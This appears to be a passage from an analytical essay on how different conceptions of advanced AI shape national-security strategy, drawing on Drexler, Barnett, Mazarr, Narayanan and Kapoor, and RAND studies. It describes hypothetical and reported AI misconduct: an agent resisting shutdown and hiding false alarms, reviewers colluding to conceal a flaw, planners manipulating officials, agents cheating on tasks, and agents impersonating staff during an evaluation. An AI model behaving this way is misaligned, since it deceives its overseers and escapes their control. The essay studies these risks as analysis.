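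Officials and officers compare the plans. The small satellites cost the most, but the network could lose many of them and still work. The satellites and radars would provide two independent checks on every alarm if they had separate software. People have to decide how much a lower risk of a false alarm is worth, and they choose the third plan with separate software. One AI system then designs the radar software and another designs the antennas. Neither is authorized to buy anything or connect to the command network. Other AI systems test the design with simulated attacks, meteors and broken sensors. If the design raises too many false alarms, the officials send it back or cancel it.

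Drexler also suggests how to stop the planners from manipulating the officials. Suppose a plan worth 80 to the country has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance if the planner describes it honestly, and a flashier plan worth 60 has a 90 per cent chance. If developers train the planner to maximise the results it brings about, the first plan has an expected value of 40 and the second 54. The planner will favour the second, or exaggerate the merits of the first to improve its chances. If developers instead train it to maximise a plan's value assuming the officials accept it, the first plan scores 80 and the second 60, and persuading the officials no longer changes the score. Drexler warns, though, that competition for customers could still favour AI advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

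Now suppose the government gives the whole job to one agent and tells it to make sure no attack ever goes undetected. The agent plans the network, builds it, runs it and reports on how well it works. It has a reason to keep adding sensors, to resist shutdown even for repairs, and to break into the rival's command system for earlier warning. It might also hide false alarms that could lead officials to close the network. If its developers had given it the right goals, it might do none of this. But officials would have no competing plan or separate reviewer, so they would find it hard to tell whether it was doing any of these things.

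Dividing work among separate AI services protects a government against its own AI. It does less to reassure a rival government, which can't see who chose the plan or why. Reliable warning of an attack makes a panicked launch less likely, but the same sensors could guide interceptors that protect the country from retaliation.

### Whether people would choose agents anyway

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but expresses doubt about many of his conclusions. One reason is that agents may be more useful than services. If one navy lets AI control its ships and another makes the AI ask permission, the first may win because it reacts sooner.

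Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they would add surprisingly little to what services can do. He accepts that speed is a reason to give AI control of tactical jobs such as guiding missiles, and expects this to happen. He thinks strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher and there is usually more time. An AI able to make excellent decisions could also offer people a set of excellent options. Even when a response must be fast, leaders can plan it well in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, has developed over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

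A missile warning makes this distinction hard to maintain, because the stakes are highest and there are only minutes to decide. Drexler thinks that a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and choose by instinct, or that people could approve flexible plans in advance. In the first case, the leader might do little more than confirm the AI's top option. In the second, the AI would make the decision within limits people had set. As Drexler argues, states don't have to hand strategy over to AI, but a state that feared being slower than its rival might hand over more than he expects.

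Drexler agrees that somebody may also build a powerful agent for reasons unrelated to efficiency. He expects people to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, partly because so many have dreamed of doing so, and he notes that advanced services would make them easier to build. He hopes that governments will already have superhuman AI services when the first such agent appears, so that it faces defenders who are at least as well equipped and have had time to prepare.

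Drexler supports this by distinguishing "supercapabilities" from Bostrom's "superpowers", such as an unmatched skill at hacking. Bostrom defines a superpower as being far better than everyone else at something, so only one actor at a time can have a particular superpower. Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by present standards. An agent with supercapabilities would have no superpowers if its opponents had the same supercapabilities. The reply fails if the agent comes first, and after the success of large language models Drexler acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought in 2019.

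### Many services acting as one

Drexler finds only a very weak case for thinking that a large set of services might behave like a single agent, even if none of its components is dangerous alone. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one, and rational agents can reach an outcome they all wanted to avoid, as Fearon's gunslingers do. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's work, which is impossible when there is only one agent.

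Drexler does allow that a collection of AI services may drift towards the intermediate aims that Bostrom attributes to agents. The world economy accumulates resources and improves its technology without a will of its own, and he expects AI services to do something similar. He also thinks that some combinations of services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A rival state might not be able to tell whether an arsenal grew by design or because many procurement programs each did their job.

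Collusion is a more specific danger, since the systems that review the missile-warning plans might all conceal the same flaw. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, assigning them opposing tasks, keeping no memory from one job to the next, and giving each system only the information it needs. A single system that reports the flaw may then be enough to expose the deception.

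Drexler's defence against collusion depends on how much the systems differ from one another. If each of ten critics has an 80 per cent chance of going along with a deception, and the critics are independent, all ten will go along about 11 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same flaw, all ten may go along 80 per cent of the time, in which case ten critics are no safer than one.

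### Barnett's update

AI development since 2019 has made those differences less certain. Developers now train a large foundation model on a wide range of data and then adapt it cheaply to particular tasks. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Drexler's report missed the importance of this method. Barnett had read the report as implying, perhaps against Drexler's intention, that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, so automation would spread gradually from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

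Barnett uses hypothetical figures to show how a general model changes the cost of automation. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, then automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion, and companies will automate most of them slowly. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 together cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett also expected very few companies to be able to afford the best foundation models, so most of the important AI systems would be built from a handful of models and might inherit their faults.

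This reintroduces something like a threshold, though not a sharp one. Barnett thinks generality increases smoothly as models grow. He estimated that training a model that could do almost everything people do would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computing as training one just general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. At the lower figure, he expected the change to be fast.

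Barnett still credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system, but a commenter disputed even that. The commenter argued that the copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same memories and largely the same values, so there were only a few AIs in the world in the sense that mattered. If such copies became agents, the commenter saw little reason for them to split into factions. Barnett answered that different prompts could give the copies different values, that nobody had yet observed groups of them coordinating, and that GPT-4 was still a bounded service.

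The two partly meant different things by "unity", one a shared origin and the other joint action. In a military setting, a shared origin could be dangerous by itself. Another commenter imagined an AI that controlled a country's armed forces and staged a coup because of a bug. Several unrelated systems could check one another, but units that all ran on the same model might fail together without any coordination.

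Concentration among a few companies does not necessarily conflict with Drexler's model, because "comprehensive" describes what the services can do, and a single company or government could own them all. One commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on a single floor of the AI company DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that the model allows for this.

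### A military lead without an agent

In 2019, Drexler allowed that a leading group could gain a decisive strategic advantage with people directing every step. If AI research sped up steeply and the group kept its best tools to itself, it could get very far ahead of its nearest competitor. It could then gain a decisive advantage through better weapons, faster production or superior hacking.

He still thinks that betting on such a lead would be reckless, because nobody can be sure how fast AI will advance, what a rival is developing in secret, or how a war between two forces using adaptive AI would go. He expects this uncertainty to last until it is too late to change course. He adds that the prospect of enormous shared wealth should make the gamble less tempting. But he warns that if one power did become confident of winning, its adversary might see a threat to its existence and strike first.

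### Questions the model leaves open

Owen Cotton-Barratt has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade and recommends it, but his *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists questions that the work mostly doesn't address. He asks when people would still want agents if they had powerful AI without them, and how concentrated the economy might become if only a few companies can compete in building very large models. He also asks how a world with so much capability could go badly wrong, at what points it could develop in different directions, and what technical or policy work would be most valuable.

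Cotton-Barratt thinks Drexler wants people to see what they could build, so that they can make better choices. He doesn't read Drexler as predicting that developers will build AI as a set of services, or quite as telling them to. On that reading, a company that builds an autonomous agent doesn't refute the model, but governments still have to deal with the agent, whatever else the company could have built.

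Cotton-Barratt also asks which effects of AI will come first. For nuclear-armed states, the order could matter as much as the eventual outcome. If AI makes submarines easier to find several years before it makes them easier to hide, both sides will spend those years unsure that they could retaliate, even if the technology favours defence in the end.

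## Gradual-arrival views, and analyses that leave the definition open

The order in which AI's effects arrive matters most if advanced AI doesn't arrive at a single moment. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to come in many small steps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. Other analysts don't commit to one account of what advanced AI will be, and look for advice that would be sound under several.

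### A thousand small steps

Mazarr describes superintelligence as AI that can perform thousands of functions as well as people can, and some of them dramatically better. This sets a lower bar than the usual definition and makes gradual arrival easier to imagine, because a system could master those functions a few at a time.

He expects the advance to be uneven. He thinks greater intelligence will not bring proportionate results in biology, much of science and strategic decision-making, because causes there are too tangled and chance plays too large a part. Even where AI helps a great deal, people will still have to validate its discoveries and factories will have to make the goods, which will probably take years. He also thinks superintelligence will require training methods beyond those used for today's language models. The more varied the technical routes, the more unevenly he expects capabilities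 to appear.

As an invented example, suppose one state is a year ahead of its rival in each of ten militarily useful fields. If breakthroughs in all ten come in the same year, then for the next year the leader has ten capabilities that its rival lacks. If they come one a year for ten years, the leader is never more than one capability ahead. Mazarr concludes that no single moment will allow a state to impose absolute hegemony. He is responding to MAIM's proponents, who wrote that a country "with sole possession of superintelligence" might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

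But a lead in one capability may be decisive if that capability is finding submarines. Mazarr's conclusion requires that no single field be decisive and that the steps be slow. He offers less support for the first condition than for his claim that progress will be uneven. On the second, he says only that the process will probably take longer than some advocates have suggested, but a thousand steps could fit into a single year if AI did most of the research.

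He grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. A government that expected a sudden, all-or-nothing advantage might try to undermine its rival's AI industry even if no such advantage was coming. In his view, neither the United States nor China expects such an advantage yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

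### Resilient Equilibrium

If there is no decisive moment, threatening to attack a rival's data centres addresses the wrong danger. In 2026, Mazarr expected a long series of separate emergencies, perhaps starting within months. Someone might use AI to invent a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model might cause unintended harm. He thought few of the deliberate attacks would come from great powers, so those powers would do little to stop them by bombing each other's data centres.

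He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and builds it from four elements:

- Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists with AI-designed biological weapons, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.
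- Intelligence and awareness. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks to their source. Mazarr thinks this will eventually matter more than intelligence on foreign armed forces.
- Continued investment. The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell decisively behind and felt driven to desperate measures.
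- Resilience, which he considers the most important. The United States would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure. It would also strengthen cybersecurity, train the population, and prepare essential services to work in a damaged state.

Mazarr compares the goal to second-strike capability, though he has in mind retaliation by a wide range of means.

Promises not to attack are subject to Fearon's commitment problem, because a state would be most tempted to break its promise when its rival seemed close to a breakthrough. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Dispersed and well-defended data centres don't depend on trust, and they would still be useful if he were wrong about gradual arrival. The elements can also undermine each other. Good intelligence about a rival's data centres can also be used to target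 them, and a country that hides its own centres will find it harder to offer the transparency that Mazarr wants.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for doubting that AI will transform the world suddenly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should control. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

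Their forecast of slow change depends on distinguishing between stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. The products then spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause sudden change in the later stages.

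Suppose one country invents an AI method for planning military supplies in 2030, but its forces need 12 years to buy the software, retrain their officers and rewrite their procedures. A rival copies the method three years later and needs only six years to adopt it. The rival's forces are fully using it in 2039, three years before the inventor's. On this account, countries racing to invent AGI could be pursuing the wrong goal, because military advantage also depends on how quickly their forces adopt it.

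Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They don't claim that progress will stop once AI is far more advanced than today's. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

They argue that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which restates their view, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It also says that governments neglect resilience because they find it easier to justify rules for a few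 AI companies than to improve ordinary policymaking.

### Fast capabilities, slow effects

In November 2026 the two published a new statement of their position with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their position differs both from that of people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and from that of people who want technology to fit existing institutions. In medicine, for example, some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. The three ask how to make the trials faster.

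They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and intend to measure progress towards it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

Mazarr expects capabilities to arrive gradually, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect a lag between capabilities and their effects. A lag could be worse for stability, because a visible breakthrough followed by ten years of slow adoption would give a rival a motive for preventive war while it could still hope to win. The rival could also use those years to copy the breakthrough or find a defence, so the risk of war depends heavily on whether its leaders believe they can catch up.

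Some effects of AI do not depend on building factories and could come much sooner. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary argues that AI offers a first-mover advantage in cyber conflict that is "significant but perishable". A state is in a vastly better position if it repairs its own software before anyone attacks it, or if it gets into its opponent's systems first. Danzig thinks it is a mistake to wait for a "messianic" AGI instead of acting on the uneven advances that AI is already making. Like Mazarr, he drops the idea of a threshold, but he concludes that the US defence establishment should hurry.

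### Five problems in place of one definition

Other analysts start from the problems that AGI could cause and say little about what it would be. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes AGI only as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The wonder weapon he warned senators about is the first of five things that he says could go wrong:

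- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot answer in kind.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for instance by helping those who hide more than those who search.
- It might become a "malicious mentor" that guides people with no expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- It might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs, and resist being turned off.
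- The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, because states act on what they think their rivals can do.

Only the case of AI as an independent actor requires agency, and only the wonder weapon case requires sole possession. A broad shift in power requires none of the four claims in the single-agent picture. Mitre adds that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Expert help for terrorists becomes more dangerous as more people have access to the AI, so it does not depend on sole possession. Instability can arise without AGI if leaders expect AGI to arrive.

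Mitre offers the list for testing strategies. In the interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (RAND, 2025), he says no strategy should "over-optimize" for one problem. An American Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who cares only about keeping the lead, but it might provoke China to race. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI, but another country might use the pause to get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

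The list can also help find common interests. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country alone can manage the danger from terrorists with new weapons or from autonomous agents that set off a crisis. But Mitre's list assigns no probabilities, so two officials could accept all five problems and still disagree about which deserves funding.

### One volume, several meanings of AGI

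*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. When the editors commissioned the papers, they did not ask for a particular definition of AGI, racing or stability. They noticed afterwards that most of the papers defined AGI as a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person and with some autonomy. The definitions differ in their details a good deal more than this summary suggests.

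Sarah Kreps defines AGI as a system capable of autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several cognitive domains. She describes it as an engine of prediction and planning, "not an artificial person", and says it could help leaders foresee how a crisis might unfold. Miles Brundage prefers not to rely on the term because people use it to mean so many different things. He predicts instead that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

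James Fearon, who devised the gunslinger example, uses "AGI" for almost anything computers can do that only people could do until recently, or that people can't do at all. He wants his arguments to cover everything from current language models to superintelligence. He considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition, and finds it more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not travel faster than light, or predict which attack route a general would choose if the general decided by tossing a coin in private.

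Karl Mueller's more demanding definition requires AGI to perform a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people, and also to improve itself and create new applications on its own. He includes the last two abilities because enthusiasts' forecasts of explosive growth depend on them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe define AGI as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people across most economically valuable work. They treat it as a general-purpose technology and expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so no power would have sole possession for long.

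These choices lead to very different dates, so a warning about "the period before AGI" could refer to two years or to thirty. By Fearon's definition, AGI already exists in some form. Brundage expects a version limited to computer work by the end of 2027, and Vaynman and Volpe think AGI could emerge in the early to mid-2030s. Mueller doesn't expect his version before the 2030s, and Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, roughly between 2040 and 2055.

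The editors present Kreps and Brundage as disagreeing about speed, since she thinks faster and more open development could be safer and he thinks haste is itself dangerous. They disagree partly because they expect different kinds of AI. A tool that improves leaders' forecasts is worth having sooner, but it is much less obvious that governments should hurry to automate nearly all computer work, which could also help hackers and makers of biological weapons.

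### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to give advice that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. Mueller says in a RAND (2026) podcast that they use "AGI" as shorthand for a broad range of AI considerably more advanced than today's, which could match people at a fairly wide range of functions and do much of the work of improving itself. He says they are "not particularly wedded" to a definition. Most of their argument would hold whether advanced AI was a single unified system or something else with similar capabilities.

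They compare the United States to a crew shooting rapids rather than rowing in a regatta, because a government has only limited control over how fast AI advances, can't see far ahead, and has to keep the boat upright. They borrow the term "rideout" from nuclear strategy, where it meant the ability to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. They want the competition over AI to become more forgiving, as the nuclear standoff did by the late 1960s, when both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike.

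They don't propose to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter the AI-enabled forces of its adversaries, and keep its long-term options open. Mueller had set out the protective measures in more detail in his 2025 chapter:

- active defences that stop an attack before it reaches its target
- concealment and deception, so that the attacker aims at the wrong place
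- hardening, which means one thing for a data centre facing a missile and another for an engineer facing bribery or assassination
- spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries, and the means to rebuild, so that no single loss is crippling

A government mostly has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Mueller also discusses threats of retaliation and positive incentives, but warns that a country can't maximise its protection while keeping itself vulnerable to reassure a rival. He favours measures that do little to frighten anyone, such as better ways to trace a covert attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, though he admits that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

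The strategy does seem to apply largely regardless of whether advanced AI is one system or a thousand, since a country needs backup data centres either way. Whether AI can act on its own matters more. Dispersed computing with plenty of spare capacity is hard for a foreign power to destroy, and for the same reasons its owners may find it hard to shut down an AI that has escaped their control. Mueller's chapter sets aside the possibility that AI might seize military forces and start wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. The strategy also assumes that states will go through a period of transition. Spare data centres would not protect them if the first state to reach AGI could disarm its rivals within a week.

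### Definitions and conclusions compared

Other analyses assume a threshold, partly because a mathematical model of a race has to specify when the race ends. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, two states repeatedly choose between restraint, open racing and secret cheating until AGI arrives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds wonder weapons that come with AGI breakthroughs. Zweibelson also assumes a sharp break, expecting warfare to be disrupted immediately and totally once AI exceeds human ability.

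The third column of the table gives the claims that each argument relies on. The writers may believe more than their arguments need.

| Analysis | What it means by advanced AI | Claims it assumes | Main policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr | AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people or better | None; he rejects threshold and sole possession | Mutual restraint, good intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience |
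| Kapoor and colleagues | A transformative general-purpose technology | None | Reform institutions and make resilience central |
| Frelinger and Mueller | A broad range of AI well beyond today's, able to do much of its own improvement | None, though the advice suits an AI that people control | Avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep options open |
| Mitre | Human-level or superhuman intelligence across many cognitive tasks | Agency for one problem, temporary sole possession for another | Test every strategy against all five problems |
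| Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues | Highly autonomous AI that equals people at most economically valuable work | None; they expect rivals to advance almost together | Leading states and companies should keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI |
| RAND's model of restraint | AGI whose arrival ends the period of repeated choices | Threshold | Build domestic oversight and means of verification early |
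| Root | AGI whose breakthroughs may bring wonder weapons | Threshold | Shared catastrophic risks could make cooperation possible |
| Zweibelson | AI beyond human cognitive ability, scale and scope | Agency and threshold | Replace conventional strategic and military frameworks |

The three analyses that recommend resilience most strongly (Mazarr, Kapoor and colleagues, and Frelinger and Mueller) use different definitions, and none relies on any of the four claims. Their agreement is some evidence that the advice is robust, but it is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three also express doubt that the first to reach AGI will win everything.

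### What openness gains and what it costs

The main argument for leaving the definition open is that nobody knows which kind of AI will arrive. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) recommends resilience as the central aim of policy because leading experts hold strong and conflicting views about AI's future. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) finds that seven typical strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, each rely on unresolved assumptions. He would rather the United States build up its advantages without committing too early or too late.

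Whether this caution is the better choice depends on how likely AGI is to give its first owner a lasting lead. Suppose that racing is worth 100 to a country if AGI does give such a lead, and minus 100 if it doesn't, because the race then ends in a crisis with no gain. Resilience is worth 30 either way. Racing is then the better choice only if the government puts the probability of a lasting lead above 65 per cent. Otherwise it should choose resilience, and it can do so without first settling what AGI is. The definition still matters, however, because evidence that raised the probability to 80 per cent would reverse the advice, and a government can't look for such evidence until it has said what the lead would consist of.

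RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI hopes to find common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements". In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest two conditions that people on different sides might accept: arrangements for living with AI in which humans keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between competing powers to build those arrangements. People can agree fairly easily on conditions this general, but it is harder to agree on whether to spend money on missile-proof data centres or on ways to switch them off.

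Definitions vary widely across RAND's own publications. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), which describes a strategy game, defines AGI as AI that equals people in most if not all domains, while Frelinger and Mueller require only a fairly wide range of functions. Jackson's "advanced AI" includes systems that already exist. Someone who reads in one paper that AGI is years away and in another that its effects have begun may see a contradiction when the papers are about different things.

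Such confusion could affect what governments do in a crisis. In Predd and colleagues' exercise about a Chinese crash programme, the players wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage, and an assessment team would need to know what to look for. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity also recommended action against China's AI progress, so the undefined term allowed fears that had little to do with the available evidence to influence their recommendations.

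Analysts can leave the definition of AGI open and still say exactly what they expect. Brundage, for example, specifies a set of tasks, a standard of performance and a date, the end of 2027. Readers can check whether this forecast comes true without deciding whether such a system would count as AGI.

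## What the AI systems built so far show

Nobody can check Brundage's forecast until the end of 2027, but the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 already provide some evidence on the four claims in the single-agent picture. Although what holds for these systems may not hold for much more capable ones, the evidence is useful because people used to argue about agency and unity almost entirely from thought experiments.

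### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel proved in 88 hours that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

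All the agents ran on one unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company divided them into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, staff moved agents from other work to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff used a separate AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

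The project's agents look more like a workforce than a single mind. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which fits Drexler's claim in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that practice is moving toward his view. But the project can't show how 10,000 copies would behave if nobody directed them. People had set the agents' goal, so the agents had little occasion to split into factions or to combine against the people in charge.

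A second large team of agents provides weaker evidence that many agents can act together as one researcher, because it isn't yet clear how much people guided them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said it had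 not trained Claude on users' conversations.

### One model, many copies

Barnett and his critic disagreed about whether many copies of GPT-4 were one AI or many. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model that can work separately or together. This comparison could support either answer, because a country can sign a treaty or go to war as a unit even when it is full of people who disagree.

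In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents. The agents would differ from one another instead of being copies, and none would be general on its own. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone. They expect such networks partly because a business won't pay for the best model if a cheap specialist is good enough. In their view, AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents.

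They credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea but are more worried by it than he is. A group of agents might develop aims that differ from those of its members, as a corporation can, and developers who test one model at a time wouldn't notice. People might even do some of the narrow jobs in such a network while the agents set its objectives. Patchwork AGI could also consist of copies of a single model, which the researchers think would reduce conflict within the network. Less conflict would help the network's owner but would be a drawback for anyone relying on the agents to check each other.

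Whether copies of a model count as one system depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a government runs 1,000 copies in its supply offices, each with instructions to look after one base. When trucks are short, the copies compete for them and act like 1,000 separate systems. But if a fraudster finds a phrase that makes the model approve any invoice, it works on every copy, so for the fraudster they are one system. It is harder to say whether all 1,000 might refuse the same order, because that depends on how far their shared training outweighs their separate instructions.

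OpenAI's project shows that thousands of copies can work together on a task that people set, but it provides no evidence that they would act together for a purpose of their own, which the single-agent picture requires.

### Goals of their own

Some consumer products already act without waiting for instructions. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. But acting unprompted does not by itself show that a system has lasting goals of its own, since a thermostat does it too.

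Cheating is more revealing, because an agent that cheats is doing something its users don't want. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

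The range suggests that cheating isn't an inevitable result of greater ability, since some of the most capable models cheated least and the rates for two models from one company differed nearly eightfold. It doesn't show that any model has lasting goals. A model may cheat only to complete the task, as a student may copy an answer only to pass an exam. Even a low rate can produce many cases when there are many agents. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate held across 10,000 similar runs, about 80 would involve cheating.

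AI agents can also misbehave outside the task they are given. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists an incident report in *Our latest work* about three events in October 2026. During another organisation's alignment evaluation, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. An evaluation is a bounded exercise, so this is a small piece of evidence that bounded tasks alone are not enough to keep agents within bounds.

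Reports from Apollo Research and others in late 2026 describe some models reasoning about how training will shape them, which is closer to the goal-protecting behaviour Bostrom predicted.

An agent with lasting goals would have to keep them across situations, and current models often seem to lack that consistency. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If developers struggle to give a model a consistent character, it is less plausible that a model has accidentally acquired a goal that governs all its behaviour.

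Poor generalisation makes it less likely that a model has a single hidden purpose, but doesn't rule it out, because some training does carry over to very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Poor generalisation also creates a risk for governments, since a model that obeys orders in every test might not obey them in a crisis unlike any of the tests.

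### Jumps in some abilities and gaps in others

AI progress sometimes comes in large jumps. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on 28 August 2026 and published the proof 11 days after that date. It described the model's performance as a "step change". When two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023.

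The AI systems built so far don't point to a single moment when advanced AI arrives, because models that excel in one field still fall short in others. On 17 November 2026 Epoch published results from testing six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index of general capability. Three days later a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude had found the proof, with the mathematician guiding the approach. The contrast between mathematical success and failure at everyday work is less exact for Navier–Stokes, because the model that solved it was stronger than the ones OpenAI had released.

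Leading models also differ in how often they guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of such questions. The firm had earlier found a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

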